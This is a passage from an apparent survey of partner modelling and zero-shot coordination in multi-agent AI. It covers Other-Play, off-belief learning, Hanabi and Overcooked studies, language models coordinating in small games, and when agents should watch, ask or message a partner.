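A sensible rule is to reason one order above the partner. If the agent is unsure of its partner's order, it can treat the possible orders as types and give each a probability. Suppose that in the two-job example both agents went near last round, and the agent gives its partner probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being order 0, 1 and 2. Orders 0 and 2 would now go far and order 1 would go near, so the partner will go near with probability 0.3. This is below the break-even point of 0.625, so the agent should go near, which earns 8.2 on average.

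To decide how many orders to include, the agent can work upwards from order 0 until a predicted policy repeats. Zhang and Sarkar point out that a repeat must eventually occur if the number of options is limited. Higher orders only repeat earlier predictions, so the agent can ignore them. In the corridor, the first repeat occurs at order 2. If the policies keep changing, order 2 is still a sensible limit for a human partner, since *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* cites evidence that people typically go no further.

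The rule has several exceptions. If adding the first level changes nothing and the team is still doing badly, as in the grid example, the designer should improve the level-0 model instead of adding more levels. If the partner is adapting by the same rule, the agent needs some randomness, or the two need fixed roles, so that they don't keep correcting themselves at the same time. A robot learning from a person should interpret the person's actions literally unless it has good evidence that this person teaches in the way its model expects. If most replies to the partner work about equally well, estimating the partner's order may not be worth the computation.

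## Training for partners not met before

An agent can acquire a partner model through training without anyone designing it. In self-play, a learning program controls every member of a team and adjusts their policies together until the team scores well. Each agent learns to respond to the partner it trained with, so it acts as if every new partner will behave the same way. Researchers test this assumption by comparing the agent's score with its training partner (self-play) to its score with partners from separate training runs (cross-play).

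In the two-job example, self-play soon leads to one agent always going near and the other always going far, which earns 10. Nothing in the game determines which agent does which, so about half of training runs will settle on each arrangement. If designers train pairs separately and then mix them, half of the mixed teams still split the jobs and earn 10. In a quarter of the teams both agents go near and earn 4, and in the remaining quarter both go far and earn 0, so the average is 6. The maximin policy described earlier needs no training and earns 6.25 with any of these partners.

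### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a simpler game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together through self-play always settle on a lever worth 1, because they can agree on one during training. When two agents trained separately in this way are paired, they match about one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11.

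Other-Play changes the training so that the agents can't rely on such an agreement. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming its parts without changing the rules or rewards, such as swapping two levers that pay 1. In each training game, it applies a random renaming φ to the partner's policy, and it looks for the policy that maximises

average over φ of value(own policy, φ(partner's policy))

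When the levers are renamed at random, an agent that always pulls the third lever matches its partner only one time in nine. The renaming never changes the 0.9 lever, so the agents learn to pull it. They earn a reward of 0.9 when paired, even if they trained separately.

Other-Play also contains an implicit partner model, because it assumes that the partner was trained with Other-Play too. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses the method, the other can do no better than to use it as well. But an Other-Play agent scores nothing with a self-play agent, because it chooses the 0.9 lever and the self-play agent never does. The designers therefore have to agree on a training method, though not on a lever.

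Other-Play needs the game's symmetries as input. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that even with this information, separate runs can settle on incompatible policies in a two-stage lever game. It proposes adding a tie-breaking rule.

### Self-play agents and people in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested self-play agents with people in a simple version of Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers made about 16 recordings of pairs of people playing in each of five kitchens. They trained a neural network to imitate the people in half of this data, then trained an agent to cook with the imitator. They trained a second imitator on the other half to use as a test partner.

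Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the imitator used for testing. Agents trained in a small population had the same problem. The agent trained with an imitator did much better with the test imitator than either of these.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator earned the most in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, its advantage over the agent trained by self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

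The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the self-play agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents would usually go round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way, making up for the agents' poor partner model.

Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play works better in competitive games such as chess than in cooperative ones. The agent gains when an opponent plays worse than expected, but it can lose when a teammate does, because it may be relying on the teammate's best move. In one of their examples, the agent aims for a reward of 8 and gets 1.

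### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can spend one of a limited number of hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The game ends after three wrong plays. Because hints are scarce, good teams use conventions that give them extra meaning.

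Self-play agents invent conventions that unfamiliar partners may not understand. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card". They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, starting from a self-play method called SAD.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
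|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

For Other-Play, the researchers shuffled the colours. The prediction task trained agents to judge whether each of their own cards was playable. It raised the cross-play score more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards.

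Twenty members of a board-game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Shuffling colours doesn't prevent every private convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are renamed.

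### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from grounded information, which is true whatever the partner's habits. If a partner points out a green card, the card is green, but whether the hint also means that the card is playable depends on a convention.

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, while planning as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on:

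1. The designer chooses π₀, usually a policy that acts at random.
2. A neural network learns to predict an agent's hidden cards from what the agent has seen, assuming that everyone has followed π₀.
3. At each turn in training, the method draws a possible hand from this network. It simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply under π₁, then uses the result to improve π₁.
4. Once π₁ has settled, the designer can use it as the next π₀ and repeat the process, which adds a level of reasoning.

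The value of an action is therefore

Q(action) = Σ P(hidden state | what the agent has seen, π₀) × [reward + future value under π₁]

A random partner is equally likely to give a hint regardless of the card's other properties, so at level 1 the agent learns only the hint's grounded information.

"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no loss, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and score 1. Bob can also decline to guess and score 0.5. In half of the self-play runs, the agents learn to use the light to mean "cat", and in the other half "dog", so pairs from different runs average about zero. At level 1 of off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light and would decline to guess.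 Alice would score 0.5 by signalling, 1 by ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 by removing the barrier, so she removes it.

An order-1 agent in the usual sense would expect Bob's future actions to be random too. If Bob chose at random among his three options, he would earn 0.17 on average, even when he could see the animal. Alice would then expect to lose 4.83 by removing the barrier, so she would end the game for a reward of 1. Off-belief learning finds the better solution because it doesn't assume that a partner whose past actions are hard to interpret will act randomly in future.

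In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also tested agents with a program that imitated people's online games.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how well a team can do without conventions. Self-play and cross-play scores are nearly equal because, in theory, the method produces exactly one policy for a given π₀.

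That guarantee covers only games in which players take turns. For simultaneous choices, the designer can put the players in an order and hide the first choice from the second player, but this doesn't solve the lever game. If the second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, each lever that pays 1 has an expected payoff of 0.10, and the lever that pays 0.9 has an expected payoff of 0.09. The second player therefore chooses at random among the nine levers that pay 1, the first does the same, and they earn 0.11 on average.

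### When a partner does what the model rules out

Some of the strongest Hanabi programs search during play. They work out which hands they could be holding, then simulate the rest of the game for each possible move. One of them, SPARTA, averages 24.61 points in self-play, as Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) report in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Such a search weights each hand by

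P(hand | history) ∝ P(hand) × ∏ P(partner's action | hand, assumed policy)

These weights are exact only if the partner really follows the assumed policy.

Suppose a card has a 0.3 chance of being playable, and the program models its partner as giving a colour hint half the time if the card is playable and never otherwise. After a colour hint, the program raises that probability to 1. If the partner gave the hint for another reason, the true hand may have a weight of zero, and more searching won't help because the search skips hands with zero weight. If a later hint proves that the card isn't playable, every hand has a weight of zero and the program has nothing left to search.

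The program can avoid this by giving unexpected actions a small probability, as ROTE does. If the assumed policy also gives such a hint 5% of the time when the card isn't playable, the program's belief rises to only 0.81, and later evidence can correct it. Under a random π₀, the belief stays at 0.3, which is safe but wastes the hint if the partner does follow the convention.

Search can work with strangers if the policy it assumes they follow resembles their actual one. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) kept its search close to a policy learned from human games. In anonymous games with varied human partners, the resulting agent did better than human experts who had over 500 hours of practice. An agent that was trained to respond to imitated humans and used no search also did better than the experts. The experts still did better when paired with each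 other.

### Training with a population

A designer can also broaden an agent's hidden partner model by training the agent with many partners. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, trains a set of self-play agents and saves copies of each at several stages of training, so that the set includes unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. It then trains one agent to maximize its average reward across all these partners.

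Training with a set of partners prepares an agent for new ones only if the set includes partners like those it will meet. In the lever game, every fully trained self-play agent pulls a lever that pays 1, so an agent that trains with them never learns to use the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi in 2020 and got low cross-play scores. They noted that the method must also fail in the lever game.

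Self-play agents also lack human preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this and makes a worthless mixture of onions and tomatoes, because its training partners were all trained to maximize the score. The paper recommends adding partners with varied preferences, even if these lower the score.

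*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains partners to use deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the resulting agent, CoMeDi, scored higher on average than an expert human partner. But only 47% of 5,000 situations it encountered with people clearly matched one of the conventions, so some of its success may have come from practising in more situations.

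Even a varied training population can produce an agent suited to the most common type of partner. Suppose nine in ten training partners are nearest-first and the rest are zone keepers. A partner then goes near with probability 0.83 on average, so an agent that can't tell the two types apart always goes far, and loses 6.8 a round with every zone keeper. An agent with memory can learn to adjust, as the recurrent agents described earlier did. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds a step that infers the partner's intention and adapts the agent's strategy to it.

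### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues raised an objection to their own results. An imitation of a person behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes an agent to more situations, which might help even if the imitation is nothing like a person. They thought this explanation unlikely because population training should have helped in the same way, and because planning programs, which can handle any situation, also did badly when they had the wrong model of their partner.

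In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the objection. They let ten agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then kept training only with itself, but started its games from the saved situations.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play with saved situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
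| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, self-play agents already worked well with separately trained partners. In the other three, most of the failure disappeared even though no agent had trained with a new partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. High scores in Overcooked, including many in the studies above, are therefore weak evidence of good partner modelling.

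But the objection doesn't explain everything. Even with the saved situations, agents scored 71 points less with others than with themselves in Coordination Ring, and 44 less in Counter Circuit. The saved situations also came from the agents later used as test partners, whereas a designer preparing an agent for unknown partners can't collect the situations those partners will create.

The researchers then built kitchens in which coverage alone should not be enough, because one agent sees the recipe and the other doesn't. In "grounded coordination", the first agent can press a button to reveal the recipe, but doing so carries a penalty. In "test-time protocol", there is no button, but both agents learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could develop a signal during the game. In "demo cook", the second agent has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. The table gives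 scores for the simple version of each kitchen, with cross-play scores in the last four columns.

| Kitchen | Self-play with itself | Self-play | Saved situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Saved situations helped a lot in demo cook, where the partner's ordinary actions reveal the recipe, but much less when the agents had to agree on what a signal meant. Fictitious Co-Play did best in the first two kitchens but still earned far less than self-play agents did when paired with themselves. Its population was fairly small, so a larger one might do better.

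More recent methods also address hidden information. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to infer where an unseen partner is and how it tends to behave. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same prominent objects, which gives them a common signal that doesn't depend on who they trained with. Both methods improved results with unfamiliar partners.

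### Varying the environment instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent in many different kitchens, so that it would have to learn more general ways of cooperating through self-play. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this by training agents only through self-play, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens.

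The first experiment used a game much like the two-job example, in which two players must move to different green squares. Agents that always trained on the same grid learned fixed rules such as "I go up and you go down", which failed with partners who had learned the reverse. Agents that trained on random grids scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

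Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored nothing in 100 new Overcooked kitchens. Nor did agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner and trains the agent to predict its actions. Comparing them with agents trained on varied kitchens is lopsided, because each had trained in only one kitchen. The results in the five standard kitchens are more persuasive. The agents trained on varied kitchens had never seen these five, but they had higher cross-play scores there than agents that had trained in them.

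Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. E3T scored highest, but people preferred the agents trained on varied kitchens, which they found less frustrating and better at adapting. They also collided with these agents less often. The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts readily to a person may score lower when the person's plan is poor.

These results fit the view that much of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. Every player can see the whole kitchen, so the results don't show whether varied training also helps when partners have to interpret each other's signals. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get some of the same variety without building new environments by blocking certain situations during training (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*). This exposes the agent to a wider range of imperfect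 partners, and they report good results with people.

### Human-like partners in Hanabi

Hanabi remains a harder test because players depend on hints. Dizdarević and colleagues trained stand-ins for human players on 101,096 two-player games from an online community and let other researchers use them as test partners, but released only 1,858 of those games for training. The table shows the first two-player results, where three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

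| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 |
| Imitator alone | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. Fictitious Co-Play trained with 144 saved partners but did little better than Other-Play. The imitator predicted people's moves in recorded games much better than off-belief learning did, yet it scored only a tenth as much. It had learned what people do in typical positions and played badly once the game left those positions.

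More human data would probably change the ranking. When the researchers trained an imitator on all the games and then trained an agent to respond to it, that agent scored 22.59. The agent had an advantage in this test because the stand-ins had learned from the same games. The stand-ins also follow one community's conventions, and the researchers have not yet checked the scores with real people.

### Language models as new partners

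Language models haven't trained together on these games, but they have read many of the same descriptions of how people play. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier in Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, depending on the number of players and the prompt, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. When different models played together, their score was between the scores that each earned with copies of itself. Their scores did not collapse as those of self-play agents do with new partners, perhaps because the language models share some human conventions.

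Language models do worse when no convention is available. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play the cat-and-dog game. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Removing the barrier would have guaranteed 5 points.

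More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the barrier almost every time, while several larger ones turned the light on whichever animal they saw. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical copy, as self-play implicitly assumes. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from 75%. It turned the light on for both animals, so even a copy of itself could not use the signal to tell them apart.

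Labels can help or hinder coordination. When models wrote programs for both players, many of the programs relied on alphabetical order. In a small card game with options labelled A and C and actions numbered 1 and 2, this led nearly all of them to the same convention. Methods that ignore labels would have earned a safer, lower reward. In the cat-and-dog game, some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and paired "cat" with "off". The order can also change with the language, since the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

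Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a few principles and include them in every agent's prompt. Their version tells agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good alternative. Like Other-Play, this requires agreement on a general rule but not on what to do in a particular game. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the barrier. Failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, though the instructions had little effect on models that wrote programs. The instructions also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have developed a signal as they played, because the models kept choosing the safe option.

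## Deciding when to watch, ask or predict

An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner can predict what the partner will do, but it can also watch the partner for a while or ask. Watching takes time and asking interrupts the partner, so the agent has to judge whether the information is worth the delay or interruption.

### What an answer is worth

The value of an answer is the difference between what the agent expects to earn with it and without it:

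value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward given the answer) − best expected reward without it

In the two-job example, an agent that considers both types equally likely goes to the near job and expects to earn 6.7. If the partner first reveals its type, the agent can pick the right job and expects 8.9, the average of 9 with a nearest-first partner and 8.8 with a zone keeper. Learning the type first raises the agent's expected first-round earnings by 2.2.

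Suppose the agent doesn't ask, but sees which job its partner takes in the first round. If the partner goes near (probability 0.55), the agent goes far in the next round and expects 7.73. If the partner goes far, the agent goes near and expects 8.33. The weighted average is 8.0, so an answer is worth only 0.9 in the second round. It is worth 0.55 in the third and 0.42 in the fourth, because the agent has already learned much of the same information by watching.

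The agent could instead ask which job the partner is about to take. It would then always take the other job and earn 10, so the answer is worth 3.3 in the first round. Even an agent that knows its partner's type gains 1.1 a round by asking, since both types sometimes depart from their usual job, but it has to ask again every round.

An agent calculates these values from its own beliefs, so it may not ask when its model is wrong. After 20 rounds with the strictly alternating partner, which it mistakes for a zone keeper, the agent calculates that learning the partner's type would add only about 0.01 a round, while a description of the partner's real habit would add 3. Here, the agent would do better to ask when its model fails a statistical test of the kind described earlier.

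### Asking only when the answer could change the plan

In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) studied a robot that fetches tools for a worker without knowing which workstation the worker is heading for. The robot can infer this from the worker's route or ask whether the goal is among certain stations, but asking takes up a turn for both of them.

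A question can help only while the worker's route hasn't revealed the goal and the robot's best next move depends on that goal. In one of the paper's examples, two agents have to go to different goals, and the teammate's route may not reveal its goal until the fifth step. If the agent has to choose a direction at step 4, asking can help at steps 4 and 5. If it starts further away and doesn't have to choose until step 7, it will know the teammate's goal by then without asking.

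The fifth step is the worst case, and most routes reveal the goal sooner. To find the average, Macke and colleagues calculate an "expected divergence point", the number of steps until the teammate does something that wouldn't suit the other goal. When moves have certain results, their formula simplifies to

D(situation) = 1 + Σ P(move | true goal) × D(next situation)

where the sum runs over the moves that would suit both goals. If the teammate makes such a move half the time, and its next move always reveals the goal, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 steps. In the example above, the average is two steps for one goal and three for the other, so a question is worth less than the worst case suggests.

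In tests on 100 random layouts with 50 workstations, each question carried a penalty of half a step, plus up to another half step for each station it named. With no penalty for naming stations, the method did about as well as simpler rules for asking, but it did much better than they did as that penalty rose. It asked 23% fewer questions at the highest penalty than at the lowest, and consistently did better than a robot that never asked.

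The method assumes that the worker answers truthfully and always takes a shortest route. The robot rules out a goal as soon as the worker makes a move that isn't on a shortest route to it, so a single detour by a real person could make the robot discard the true goal. The calculations also took several hours per layout, though the robot can do them before the task begins.

### What to tell a partner and what to ask

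*Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) looks at what partners should talk about. Pairs of people, each with only part of the plan, built materials together in a block world and coordinated by text chat. The researchers trained neural networks on recordings of these sessions to predict which steps of the plan each player was missing.

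The networks were much better at predicting gaps in the partner's knowledge than in the player's own. Their F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of gaps found, was 17% to 21% for the player's own gaps. For the partner's gaps it was 71%, rising to 75% when the network also modelled the partner's intentions and the purpose of each message. The partner's gaps are easier to find because the network only has to check the steps its own player knows, rather than every possible link between materials. Bara and colleagues therefore recommend telling partners what they seem to be missing and asking them about one's own gaps. They didn't test whether teams that follow this advice finish sooner.

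Partners also need to exchange the right kind of information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate* (2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a job requires and another knows which type arrived. If all four combinations are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it knows about. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they would learn whether the connector fits the job if they named the types.

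A message also adds little if the partner already has the information in it. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) found that talking hardly helped when agents could see each other's actions, but became important when they couldn't. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a message channel didn't improve results, because it mostly carried status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's outcome.

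### Watching, sharing and predicting in household tasks

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* measured the effects of watching, sharing and predicting separately. A simulated human and a robot did household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen, and a language model planned for each of them. They couldn't discuss their plans. The researchers switched three features on or off independently:

- **Seeing the partner's state.** While they were in the same room, each agent saw what the other was doing, such as picking up an apple, and which objects the other could see.
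- **Sharing object knowledge.** While they were in the same room, the agents pooled everything they knew about where objects were and what condition they were in.
- **Predicting.** Before choosing an action, each agent had to name its partner's next one.

The researchers ran all eight combinations with four language models on the same 1,000 tasks. The table shows the results without prediction. Each cell lists wasted effort (the share of actions that were unnecessary rearrangements), followed by the average number of simulator steps.

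| Model | Neither | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% / 4,214 | 58.5% / 4,022 | 69.6% / 4,914 | 58.5% / 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% / 3,056 | 36.5% / 3,425 | 43.0% / 3,041 | 36.5% / 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% / 4,118 | 33.0% / 3,193 | 38.2% / 3,081 | 33.3% / 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% / 3,857 | 28.1% / 3,112 | 34.8% / 2,951 | 27.5% / 2,794 |

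Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every model, probably because an agent that sees its partner carrying a cup can avoid fetching it. Sharing object knowledge reduced searching and shortened tasks by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, but barely changed how often they succeeded.

Object knowledge alone made the smallest model worse on every measure, with its success rate falling from 60.9% to 54.3%. The paper suggests that the model couldn't distinguish which changes in its records the partner had caused, because the shared information wasn't labeled with its source. Adding that label would be a simple fix, but the researchers haven't tested it.

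Requiring a prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The table shows success rates without and with prediction.

| Model | Neither | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
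| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

The paper attributes this to premature commitment. An agent predicts that its partner will do a job, treats the job as taken care of, and leaves it undone. This can also happen in the two-job example. At even odds, the partner picks the near job with probability 0.55. An agent that treats this prediction as certain goes to the far job and earns 5.5, while an agent that weighs both possibilities goes to the near job and earns 6.7.

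Some of the results support this explanation. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that the agents were leaving more work to each other. The agents also predicted poorly, naming the right type of next action at most 35% of the time. With DeepSeek, the loss in success shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as its robot's predictions became more accurate, though this pattern wasn't clear with the other models.

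The worse results may have other causes. The prediction condition also made the prompts longer by adding a description of what the partner could do. Each model could write at most 250 tokens (pieces of words) per decision, so reasoning about the partner may have left less room for planning its own action. The experiment therefore shows that forcing these models to write down a single prediction hurt their performance, but not that an agent would do worse if it used a set of probabilities.

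The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. The consistent direction of the 16 comparisons is stronger evidence, although the comparisons aren't independent, because they share the same tasks and four models. Sharing was also instant and error-free, which a real system couldn't guarantee, and a language model played the human.

In a further test, the two Llama models had the location of everything from the start. Prediction still lowered success in all four comparisons, though by no more than 1.6 points for the larger model. Between 86% and 94% of the wasted effort remained, so most of it came from poor coordination rather than missing information about objects.

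The robot completed more than half of the subtasks in every run, but it usually finished first and left the human working alone. One likely reason is that only the human could clean, fill or switch things on, often after the robot had moved them. Seeing the partner's state and sharing object knowledge shortened the time the human worked alone but hardly changed how the agents divided the work.

### Using a partner model to decide when to talk

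Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use predictions for a different purpose. Their system, CoBel-World, predicts what a partner believes and plans in order to decide whether to send it a message:

1. The agent records its own beliefs, such as "Bob is holding a banana", and what it thinks its partner believes, such as "Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom".
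2. A language model updates these beliefs after new observations and messages, then predicts what each agent will do next.
3. If the partner seems to lack a useful fact, or the plans conflict because both agents intend to search the same room, the agent sends a message. Otherwise it carries on with its task.

In two household simulations, CoBel-World reduced the amount of text that agents sent by 64% to 79% compared with the strongest earlier system, and improved efficiency by 4% to 28%. In one of the simulations, CoBel-World teams using GPT-4o needed 52 steps, while two earlier systems needed about 60. Without the belief updates and predictions, CoBel-World needed 68.

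CoBel-World also helped when an agent using it worked with a partner that didn't. Two agents using an earlier system, CoELA, delivered 63% of their objects. Replacing one of them with a CoBel-World agent raised this to 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%.

These results differ from those of *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, where prediction did harm. One plausible reason is that a CoBel-World agent can resolve a suspected conflict by talking, so a wrong prediction may lead only to an unnecessary message. But the two studies also used different tasks and models, and CoBel-World agents agree on a set of rules before they start. Wang and colleagues warn that the language model can generate false beliefs, which then affect later decisions.

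Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, treat a message as one possible action among many. Their agent lists its uncertain assumptions, such as "the food is in the living room", and arranges them in a tree. Each path through the tree is a scenario that ends in an action, which may be a movement or a message. The agent scores each path with

score = P(scenario) × gain − λ × price

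where the gain is how much the action would help if the scenario were true, the price depends on the walking distance or message length, and λ sets how much the price matters. A language model estimates the probability and the gain.

In one household simulation with GPT-4o mini, teams using this method finished in 43 steps and sent 1.7 messages on average. Four earlier systems took 47 to 64 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages. A version without the tree sent only 0.3 messages but took 47 steps, so fewer messages weren't always better. In the other simulation, the method delivered more objects than CoELA with far fewer messages, but it used 75% more text in total, including private reasoning, so saving messages can require more computation.

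The score can undervalue an action that helps in several scenarios, because the agent scores each path separately. Suppose opening the fridge helps in two scenarios, each with a probability of 0.3, and opening the cupboard helps in one with a probability of 0.4. If the actions are otherwise equal, opening the fridge is better because it helps 60% of the time, but the agent opens the cupboard.

Seo and colleagues also had 12 people work with three versions of the agent. The participants rated the selective version higher than one that never sent messages and one that sent a message before every physical action. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work and that silence made the agent's intentions unclear.

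### When partners can stop modelling each other

Partners who already agree on how to work together may not need to predict each other. Common ground is information that partners share and know that they share, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the two-job example, an agreement that the partner always goes near and the agent always goes far earns 10 every round, compared with 8.9 when the agent knows only its partner's type.

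Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2024), in *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, simulated this with a cooperative card game in which two players have to place 98 numbered cards on rising and falling piles without discussing their hands. If one player puts down too many cards, the partner's cards may no longer fit. Each agent adjusted how eagerly it played according to what its partner did. It stopped adjusting when its partner's behaviour was stable and further adjustments no longer improved the score.

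The agents learned to place 87 to 90 cards on average, and their scores stayed there after both had stopped modelling each other. If one agent stopped too early, the pair slowly drifted towards selfish play, and they drifted faster if both did.

This failure can happen because the stopping rule requires less than the definition of common ground. An agent checks that its partner seems settled, but not that the partner has reached the same conclusion. Even real agreement can keep the pair in a routine that is good but not the best, because neither agent is looking for a better one. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest letting agents discuss their strategy, but haven't yet tested this. A simpler safeguard would be to keep watching the score and start modelling the partner again when the score falls.

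### When a colleague's answer is wrong

An answer is worth less if it may be wrong. Suppose the partner in the two-job example describes its type correctly with probability r. If the agent acts on the answer, it earns 3.3 + 5.6r on average. With r = 0.8, this is 7.78, so the answer is worth about 1.1 in the first round instead of 2.2. If r is below 0.61, the agent does better by ignoring the answer and going near.

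Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested how language models deal with unreliable answers. In each of 1,000 tasks, a main agent had to collect facts from several colleagues, decide which of three candidates qualified and calculate a number. The researchers then changed how one colleague first responded:

- A colleague answered about the wrong context, for example by reporting a clearance check for April instead of March.
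- A colleague left out a necessary detail, for example by saying that someone had 5 to 30 years of experience when the job required 12.
- A colleague didn't reply.

In every case, the main agent could get the correct information by following up. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the 13 models solved.

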